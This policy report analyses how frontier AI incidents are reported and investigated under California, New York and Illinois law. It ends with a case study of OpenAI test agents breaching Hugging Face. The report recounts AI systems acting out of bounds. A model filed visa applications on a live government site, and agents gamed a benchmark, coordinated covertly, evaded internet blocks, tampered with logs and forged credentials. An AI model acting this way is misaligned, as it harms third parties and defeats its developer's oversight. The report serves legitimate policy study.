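# Tiered incident reporting for frontier AI: when developers must notify the government and when the government may investigate

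## Background: notifying and investigating are separate decisions

An incident reporting regime is a set of rules that require or allow people who learn that something has gone wrong to tell an authority. Nuclear plants, airlines, hospitals and drug makers have worked under such rules for decades. The rules for advanced AI are new, and most concern frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun training, an AI model using more computation than a legal threshold, usually 10^26 operations.

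Any regime of this kind has to settle who reports, to whom, about what, by when, and what happens next. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives the usual answers for AI: a company sends a formal notification to a designated government body, within a set period, after an event that meets defined criteria. (The Forum is an industry body. Its members, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, would be the ones reporting.)

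Notification deadlines are hard to set because a developer may not detect an incident until long after it happens. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). A three-day deadline that ran from the event would have expired before anyone at the company knew about the incident.

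Articles on AI incident reporting often don't say what the recipient should do with a report. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reviewed 30 articles that discussed or proposed such reporting and found that 14 didn't address this. That leaves open whether the recipient would file the report and forget it or send investigators.

The law is also patchy. The United States has no federal statute specifically for the companies building the most capable systems, and no broad requirement that they tell the public about dangerous model behaviour, according to Merken and Scarcella's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026), a Reuters explainer. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with reporting duties, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. In October 2026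 a White House task force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that it assigned an official to design the disclosure process only afterwards. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), 78 of the 105 records on serious incident reporting show no provision at all. The paper compares this with the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, which has a 72-hour deadline, a named authority and fines for failing to report.

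### The terms

An *initial notice* is the short first report that a developer sends to a government body about an event, before the developer knows all the facts. For example, a developer might send a one-page message on the day its staff discover that a test agent has logged in to another company's servers, before anyone knows what the agent copied.

The *notification threshold* is the legal test an event must meet before the developer has to give initial notice. For example, a statute might require this notice whenever a model enters an outside computer system without permission.

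The *investigation trigger* is the legal test that must be met before a public body may, or must, investigate. The same statute might define it as an intrusion into a hospital's systems, or as an intrusion that the developer still cannot explain after two weeks.

*Realised harm* is death, injury, property damage or financial loss that has already occurred, such as the $25.6 million that scammers stole with the help of general-purpose AI. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Wei and Heim's example is a political deepfake that an AI system makes for a user but social media platforms take down before it spreads.

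Near misses and harm events are the top two levels of a four-level scale that Wei and Heim borrow from safety science. The lowest level is a hazard, a condition or capability that makes harm possible, such as a model's skill at writing cyberweapons. When the developer releases that model to the public, the hazard becomes a hazardous situation, which Wei and Heim call an incident waiting to happen. Nothing has happened yet at these two lower levels, so people find hazards and hazardous situations by testing models, while they find near misses and harm events by noticing what a model did.

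The ladder ranks events by their distance from harm, so some of the AI events that worry governments most are hard to place on it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the federal security agencies NSA and CISA, says a "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not those actions affect anyone outside the company. Hoefer opens with an example in which Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website, and across May and August 2026 it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. Judged by harm, this is a near miss at most, and perhaps less, since it is hard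 to see what serious harm was close, but it still looks like a control incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the boundary between incident and near miss among the field's unresolved questions.

### Four steps, from a short message to a shutdown

A complete regime can contain four steps, though few laws have all of them.

Initial notice takes the company very little effort. Someone writes down what staff have seen and whom to call, and the government learns of the event without using power over anyone.

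The fuller report comes days or weeks later. To write it, engineers have to preserve logs, reconstruct what the model did and look for the root cause. Lawyers will read every line because, as Hoefer points out, a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. Even so, the company keeps control of the evidence and decides how the report is worded.

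There is a good case for separating notification from investigation. Wei and Heim suggest a phased duty for severe AI incidents, in which developers promptly file a first report so officials can decide whether to respond, then amend it as they learn more. The Frontier Model Forum objects to deadlines that implicitly require a finished root-cause analysis, because they produce premature and unreliable reports. That objection is fair when a fuller report is due in three days, but it has little force against a short notice that is allowed to contain errors.

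In an investigation, the state takes control of the inquiry. Investigators with legal powers can compel documents, logs and testimony, or demand access to the model. The company loses staff time and some of its secrecy, and may hand over evidence that later supports a penalty. Users' privacy is also at stake, because logs of what a model did often include what people typed.

An emergency order restricts or suspends a model. It is the most intrusive measure, and it affects every customer who relies on the model as well as the developer. An order serves a different purpose from an investigation and need not come at the end of one. Officials may have to stop a model before they understand what it is doing, and they may spend a year investigating an event that never required a shutdown.

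### Why one threshold does both jobs badly

Suppose a legislature, for simplicity, writes a single test that makes an event both reportable and open to compulsory investigation.

If the test is low, it covers the visa applications. A government has good reason to want to know about those, because a model left its practice environment and acted on a live federal website more than once, months apart. It is less clear that 20 unprocessed forms justify compelled testimony. Companies would also foresee that an event that met the test could expose them to investigation, which would give them a motive to keep events out of that category. Wei and Heim describe car makers acting on the same motive when the US road safety regulator left it unclear which defect documents they had to hand over. The car makers denied that defects existed, answered requests in confusing language and insisted that the problems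 had nothing to do with safety. One of them later recalled cars for exactly the issues the regulator had identified. The parallel is loose, because the car makers were exploiting a vague rule rather than responding to a single test for both notifying and investigating.

If the threshold for notification is high, the government learns of danger mostly after someone is hurt. When OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, California officials said the event did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a think-tank brief from September 2026. Evidence from medicine suggests how much a harm-only rule leaves out. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses occur up to 300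 times as often as harm events. Nobody knows the ratio for frontier AI, and hospitals are a very different setting, but most warning signs in AI probably involve no casualties either.

A statute saying that the agency *may* investigate helps, because a sensible agency will leave small events alone. But a company deciding whether to send a notice cannot count on that restraint, and its lawyers will plan for the worst reading of the statute. Separate tests for notifying and investigating can cause delay, because a developer can dispute whether an event meets the trigger for an investigation. Officials also need a way to question a company before an event is known to meet that trigger, or they will never find out whether it does. The fuller report is the natural place for those questions.

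Several writers support separate tests for notification and investigation, for different reasons. In the GovAI brief, Zaheed Kara recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and, separately, independent investigation of incidents and near misses that are "sufficiently serious". In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues argue that lawmakers should fit each threshold to the goal it serves. They are mostly discussing which companies a law should cover, but the principle also applies here, because warning the government is a different goal from compelling a developer to cooperate.

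### The two kinds of error

Officials who must act on incomplete facts can miss a real warning or demand an unnecessary report or inquiry. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's law, describes the same dilemma for AI policy as a whole, where acting too early entrenches ineffective rules and acting too late leaves society exposed. For single incidents, simple arithmetic shows why the balance between these errors should differ for notification and investigation.

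Let *p* be the probability that an event is a sign of serious danger. Let *N* be the cost of acting when the event was harmless, and *M* the cost of failing to act when it was dangerous. Acting is the better bet when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *N*, which comes to the same thing as:

*p* > *N* / (*N* + *M*)

The numbers in this example are invented, and only their proportions matter. If a needless notice does 1 unit of harm and a missed one does 99, notice is worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger exceeds 1%. A needless investigation does far more harm than a needless notice, say 30 units. Failing to investigate a real danger does less harm than a missed notice, say 70 units, because officials who have the notice can keep asking questions and open an inquiry later, while without it nobody in government knows there is a decision to revisit. An investigation is therefore worthwhile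 only when the chance of real danger exceeds 30%.

If a law merges the tests so that every notice triggers an investigation, then by the same calculation the burden of a needless notice rises from 1 to about 31, and the break-even point for sending one rises from 1% to roughly 24%. Those figures are for society as a whole. The company bears most of *N* but only part of *M*, so its own break-even point will be higher still.

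| Step | If officials act needlessly | If they fail to act |
|---|---|---|
| Initial notice | A few hours of staff time, and one more item in the agency's queue | Nobody in government knows, and the error may stay hidden until someone is hurt |
| Fuller report | Days or weeks of engineering and legal work | Officials know of the event but not its cause |
| Investigation | Disruption, exposed secrets, less candour next time | The company's own account stands untested |
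| Emergency order | Lost revenue, and customers lose a tool they depend on | Harm continues while officials deliberate |

Needless notices do little harm only while there are few of them. Wei and Heim warn that a threshold can be so low that reports overwhelm the system. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same point at greater length and prefers to leave near misses to voluntary channels. The Forum's members have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the worry about noise is sound. It is also hard to dispute that an agency able to receive reports may lack the capacity to act on them. Wrongly issuing an emergency order and wrongly withholding one can both do enormous harm in the same case, so requiring a higher probability of danger is not enough. How soon the harm would arrive and whether anyone could undo it matter at least as much.

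### Which design choices are in play

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems across nine US industries and sorted their features into seven dimensions. The table compares these with a tiered regime for frontier developers.

| Dimension | The options | In a tiered regime |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents; accountability for harm | Disputed, and liable to differ between notice and investigation |
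| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | Mostly settled: the developer reports to a government body |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Chiefly safety, plus security when a model breaks into a system |
| Level of risk materialisation | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm event | Open: this is the core of the notification threshold |
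| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory above the threshold, with room for voluntary reports below it |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | The government knows the company; who else sees the report is open |
| Action after a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or investigation, regulatory action | Open: this is where the investigation trigger belongs |

Wei and Heim list investigation and regulatory action as separate options, and note that an investigation may or may not be punitive. A law can therefore let officials find out what happened without committing them to punish anyone. This matters because Wei and Heim think the difficulties start with the policy goal. They write that systems aiming at both learning and accountability are rare in practice, because people who fear a fine do not volunteer information. The best-known way around this is in aviation. The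 Federal Aviation Administration handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and with certain exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports in enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when the railway regulator copied the arrangement, also with NASA in charge, only 23 of some 800 railway companies joined. Separating the recipient of reports from the enforcer evidently helps in some industries but is not enough in others. AI developers compete hard and guard their technical details, so they may respond as the railway companies did.

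The seven dimensions do not cover timing or emergencies, and a drafter needs to address both. A notice that arrives two months late may be of very little use, and Wei and Heim exclude emergencies from their study.

A drafter does best to begin with the events that developers must notify, since every later step depends on what reaches the government. The deadline, the contents of the notice and the legal protection for an honest one come next, because they determine whether companies notify promptly and candidly. The drafter can decide only after these steps what further fact, beyond the notice itself, should permit an investigation. The investigators' powers come last, and the drafter may then need to revise the trigger for investigation, because the more a public body can compel, the stronger the case for requiring it to show grounds before it investigates.

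## What California, New York and Illinois require companies to report

Three American states have passed laws specifying which events frontier developers must report. The first was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. The deadlines, recipients and fines differ by state, but the list of reportable events is almost word for word the same in all three, so California's wording deserves the closest reading.

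### From a vetoed bill to SB 53

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that the California Legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, undergo outside audits and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Those incidents included events that raised the risk of a catastrophe, even if they hurt no one.

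He then convened a group of experts, whose work became the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. The final version, in June 2025, recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections as near-term priorities, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, under way. In July, he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was expanding it along the lines the experts had suggested. Newsom signed the expanded bill, which the newsletter calls a weaker sequel to the one he vetoed, on 29 September 2025.

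The veto and the report therefore moved California from regulating what developers do to regulating what they disclose. Incident reporting remained, but in a narrower form. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*), and New York and Illinois used it as one.

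### The four reportable events

California calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident". The statute, which AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces in full (AGORA is an online archive of AI laws), lists four kinds:

1. **Compromised weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury. (Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who has them, and enough computing power, can run the model.)
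2. **Catastrophe.** Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. **Loss of control.** Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury. The Act does not define loss of control.
4. **Deception.** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

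Deception is the only event on the list that a company must report even if no one has been harmed. Companies must report the other three, compromised weights, catastrophe and loss of control, only if harm has occurred.

Two of the four kinds of incident depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property loss. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or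 that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form and risks from lawful federal activity.

SB 53 does not require a developer to tell California that its model's weights were stolen unless the theft leads to death or injury. This is true even if a foreign intelligence service steals the weights of the world's most capable model and may be running it without its safeguards.

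Suppose an agent escapes its developer's control, spreads through a freight company's network and destroys $200 million worth of data. The developer probably has nothing to report, because loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and the definition of catastrophic risk sets the threshold for damage at $1 billion.

The Act's catastrophe clause is ambiguous. On a narrow reading, a catastrophic risk has materialised only when the harm passes 50 casualties or $1 billion. On a wider reading, any harm is enough once a danger of that size has begun to materialise, such as three deaths from an engineered pathogen that could have killed thousands. The Act doesn't settle which reading is right. Anyone who copies the clause should settle it, because under the narrow reading casualties could mount for days before a developer had to report anything.

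SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" a second time, slightly more broadly, in a separate chapter that protects whistleblowers. Under that definition, a compromise of model weights also counts if it leads to property damage or loss. It is unclear whether the Legislature meant to leave property out of the reporting chapter or failed to match the two texts.

### Why the deception clause is narrower than it looks

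The deception clause is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring reports of near misses, but an event must meet every condition in the clause. In a hypothetical case, a developer uses an agent for its own engineering work, and the agent rewrites its activity logs so that the monitoring software misses some files the agent has copied. The clause fits so far, because the agent used deception against its developer, the deception defeated monitoring, and nobody was running a test.

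The event would not qualify if the agent had openly switched the monitor off, because there would have been no deception. It also would not qualify if the agent had deceived a customer and left the developer's controls alone, because the deception would not have been aimed at the developer.

The exclusion for evaluations makes sense. Developers build tests to elicit deception, and a duty to report every test in which a model deceives would penalise the companies that test most rigorously. The exclusion is also narrow. It applies only to evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", so the clause still covers a model that unexpectedly deceives its developer during an ordinary coding test.

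The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a bigger obstacle. The Act sets no threshold for "materially". In the case of the rewritten logs, a company lawyer could argue that a few hidden files are not evidence of a higher risk of mass casualties. A safety researcher could reply that a model able and disposed to fool its monitors has removed one of the main defences against mass casualties. Both positions are reasonable, and the company chooses between them in private. If it decides that the event did not materially increase the risk, it does not have to tell anyone.

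The Legislature's findings describe timely reporting as a way to keep public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". But most of the incidents on the list must be reported only after somebody has been hurt. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that Wiener himself now considers this a mistake, after the law failed to cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

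### Fifteen days, and sometimes one

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), California's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the agency's secure online portal for these reports, which the public can also use. The report must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but does not have to.

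The deadline is oddly long for what the report must contain. Companies only have to provide the contents of an initial notice, which someone could write in an afternoon. The deadline would suit a fuller report, but companies never have to file one.

The deadline shortens to 24 hours if the developer finds that the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The developer must then warn an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, but need not warn the Office of Emergency Services. The rest of the law has no emergency alarm, and this rule, read literally, covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a model has escaped control and is about to cause deaths but has not yet injured anyone, the event doesn't meet the loss-of-control clause, so the 24-hour duty doesn't arise. The duty does apply after a first injury,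 when more may follow, and in cases of deception. A drafter who wants it to apply earlier should tie it to the danger itself, whether or not the event already counts as a critical safety incident.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which the Act calls large frontier developers, must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing. Internal use matters because a company may use its most capable models for months before releasing them. Officials can learn about dangerous capabilities from these summaries before any harm occurs. But the summaries are slower than incident reports because they follow a schedule. They also cover only what the company chose to assess, and they need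 not mention any particular event.

### What a report to California sets in motion

The Office of Emergency Services must review each report a developer files. It may pass the report on to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. After that, its only remaining duty is to produce an annual summary, with the companies' names removed, from 1 January 2027.

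A report under SB 53 gives no public body new investigative powers. The law does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to demand documents, question engineers or examine a model, and it does not define what would trigger an investigation. Any power the attorney general has to investigate comes from other laws. California has enacted only the first of the four steps that a complete regime can contain, and its version of that step is slow.

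Only the attorney general can enforce the law, by suing a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the revenue test. Every frontier developer must report, but the penalty clause covers only large ones, so a smaller company that fails to report breaks the law without facing a fine under it.

The same clause applies to a large developer that breaks its own "frontier AI framework", the safety plan it must write, publish and follow. The plan must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If a company also promised in its plan to tell the government about near misses, it could face a penalty for failing to do so, even though the statute doesn't require those reports. This makes voluntary promises somewhat enforceable, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to keep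 them vague.

Critical safety incident reports and the internal-use summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and competitors can't obtain them by request. The exemption doesn't keep a report from the attorney general, who may sue the company that filed it.

The attorney general may also learn of an event from an employee. SB 53 protects staff who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies even if nobody has been harmed, so a safety engineer could lawfully tell the attorney general about a near miss that the company had no duty to report to anyone. Employee reports can therefore cover more events than the company's reporting duty does, but relying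 on them as a warning system would be unwise because they depend on one person's willingness to risk a career.

### How New York gave up a test based on risk

New York started with a different idea. The New York Legislature's original RAISE bill of March 2025 defined a reportable "safety incident" by increased risk alone. The version that lawmakers passed in June, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), added actual disasters. A safety incident was now either a known case of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage caused in specified ways, or one of four events:

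- a frontier model autonomously engaging in behaviour that no user requested;
- theft, unauthorised access, malicious use, inadvertent release or escape of a model's weights;
- the critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

All four counted even if nobody was harmed, provided they occurred in a way that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The stolen weights in the earlier example would very likely have qualified, because a thief who can remove a model's safeguards can put it to lethal use. The escaped agent might also have qualified, depending on what its escape revealed about the developer's controls.

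The test still had limits. The Anthropic model filed its visa applications without being asked, but it would be a stretch to call 20 unprocessed forms demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of 100 deaths. Companies and officials would have argued about that phrase, as they can about "materially" in California, but over a far wider range of events.

Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the June bill or replace its entire text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, reached a compromise, and she signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would pass a second act to amend it. Hochul signed that second act, the New York Legislature's *S. 8828*, on 27 March 2026. It repealed the original provisions before they took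 effect and replaced them with a new article.

The new article adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of weights and loss of control now count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A failure of controls is no longer listed as a separate event. Increased risk without harm still counts only under the deception clause, and only if all of that clause's conditions are met.

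Other provisions changed too, mostly in the developers' favour. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The final text also dropped the June bill's ban on deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general's power to seek an injunction. It is stricter in one respect, since the casualty threshold fell from 100 or more people to more than 50. This makes little difference to reporting, because so few events are reportable before someone is hurt.

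### What New York kept

New York kept a shorter deadline than California. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning facts sufficient to establish a "reasonable belief" that one has. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's and has the same gap.

"Reasonable belief" addresses a weakness in California's deadline, which runs from "discovering" an incident. Whether a deception counts as an incident depends on an assessment of risk, so a company could say it had discovered nothing until it finished the assessment. A test based on facts the company already has makes that delay much harder to defend. The phrase nearly disappeared in the negotiations. Hochul's signing memo, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*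 (2025) reproduces, described a deadline that ran from the company's determination that an incident had occurred. The final text restored reasonable belief, which had been in the June bill, but kept the determination as an alternative. A developer that delayed its determination could try to argue that meeting one of the two deadlines was enough. The better reading is that either event starts the deadline running, but the text does not make this plain.

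The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief test as protections that go beyond California's. They do for events on the list, but a theft of weights that injures nobody is not on it, so no deadline applies.

Reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office must review them, must consider sending them to the attorney general, and may share them with other government bodies. Reports are exempt from New York's freedom of information law. Large frontier developers pay for the office and must give it the names of three contacts to receive inquiries from it and other government bodies. The article does not require the contacts to answer, and a report gives officials no power to compel documents, testimony or access to a model.

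The office can, however, write rules. The New York Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly companion to S. 8828, lets the office consider additional reporting requirements, including "post-critical safety incident information". New York could therefore require the fuller report that California left optional. The state could then find out what went wrong without passing another statute, although it would still be relying on the company's own account.

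Whether the office uses the power will depend partly on its staff, and it made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By mid-November, the office had opened registration for large developers, and Attorney General Letitia James had announced a dedicated unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

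### Illinois sends the report to the attorney general as well

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the law follows the same template as California's and New York's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the four-part definition of a critical safety incident.

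Its deadline is the simplest of the three. A developer has 72 hours from learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and there is no alternative deadline that runs from the company's own determination that one has occurred. The 24-hour rule is the same as in the other two states.

The report goes to two recipients at once: the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general. The attorney general, who can sue the company, therefore sees the report from the start, whereas in California and New York the attorney general may see a report if another office forwards it. Sending it directly saves time when a case is serious, but it also encourages companies to have litigators write the notice, which makes it somewhat less candid. The Act exempts reports from the state's Freedom of Information Act, but that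 protects a company only from public requests.

In Illinois, as in California and New York, a report creates no new investigative powers. Illinois does add annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary materials, and a redacted copy of the findings goes to both recipients of incident reports. The audit covers the company's safety framework, including its methods for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, so an auditor could well find an event that the company should have reported. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the audits follow a yearly schedule rather than being triggered by incidents.

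According to *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary of the law by the technology vendor Carahsoft, Illinois's penalties match New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can seek them. The reporting duty takes effect a year before the audit requirement.

A developer that operates in all three states may have to report one event to four offices on two different timetables. Each law could reduce this duplication by letting state officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards. A developer could then comply with the state's reporting rules by meeting the federal ones. Developers would still have to send New York copies of the reports, and Illinois officials could designate only a federal standard that also requires independent audits. If the states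 designated a future federal definition, it could in practice replace the four-part list. For now, the three laws compare as follows.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Compromised weights; catastrophe; loss of control; deception of the developer | The same four | The same four |
| Harm needed | Death or bodily injury for compromised weights and loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk for catastrophe; none for deception, but it must show materially increased catastrophic risk | The same | The same |
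| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same | The same |
| Recipient of the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
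| What follows | The agency reviews the report and may pass it on; no new investigative powers | The office reviews the report, may pass it on and may write rules requiring more information; no new investigative powers | Both recipients review the report and may pass it on; no new investigative powers |
| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
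| Reporting duty begins | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

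## The OpenAI breach of Hugging Face and why California required no report

SB 53 had been in effect for about six months when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers without any person directing the attack. Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. It gave each agent its own task, intended the agents to work separately, and blocked their access to the internet. It also ran the models without some of the safeguards used in its public products, to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller part to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model.

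Agents had been getting around OpenAI's limits since May, when some began leaving notes for one another in shared software during training. The notes grew into a message board. OpenAI accidentally wiped it when it rebuilt the software in early July, but agents had made another by 8 July. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside researchers who studied the agents' behaviour.

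The agents were trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions. Many had found the correct answer days earlier, but they carried on because they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it.

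Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some other internal data. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions from 9 to 13 July, according to the California State Assembly's briefing paper for lawmakers, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data and no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data.

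### Who knew, and who disclosed it

OpenAI's technical report and its public posts give the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI; staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and decide that the test need not stop |
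| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken administrator control of the shared software, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered a security incident |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents' activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face and tells the company |
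| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its part in the breach |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and the outside researchers publish theirs |

OpenAI went public only a day after making the connection, but Hugging Face had announced the breach five days earlier, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the breach itself secret. OpenAI's first announcement was also incomplete. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack.

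The June alert drew attention after the technical report came out, including in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. It concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### The breach under SB 53's definition

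SB 53 applies only to frontier models. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that does not establish whether the research model passed the law's computing threshold. If it did, the breach would still have to fit at least one of the four kinds of critical safety incident to require a report.

The breach did not qualify as a **compromised weights** incident. Even if the agents had reached a model's weights, the law would require a report only if death or bodily injury resulted, and nobody was hurt.

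The agents' conduct closely matches the definition of catastrophic risk, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts intangible property, so stolen code and data could contribute to the $1 billion in damage, but nothing that OpenAI has disclosed suggests losses near that figure. On the wider reading of the clause, any harm is enough once a danger of that size has begun to materialise. Someone could then argue that the attack might have spread to the many developers who rely on Hugging Face, but that argument is weak without evidence that the agents were moving towards those developers' systems.

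**Loss of control.** OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense of the term. Its witness at an August hearing, John Lindsay, would not say so, and told lawmakers that the term has both technical and legal meanings. The answer makes no difference under this part of SB 53, which also requires death or bodily injury.

**Deception.** The breach comes closest to meeting this part, which does not require harm.

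The test requires that the agents used deception against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. Greenblatt reports that they tried to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs. OpenAI could answer that a scoring program measures performance and is neither a control nor a monitor, and that the agents got past its real controls by exploiting software flaws, which is not deception. But the agents also forged administrator credentials, which looks like deception used to defeat a control if fooling a company's software counts as deceiving the company.

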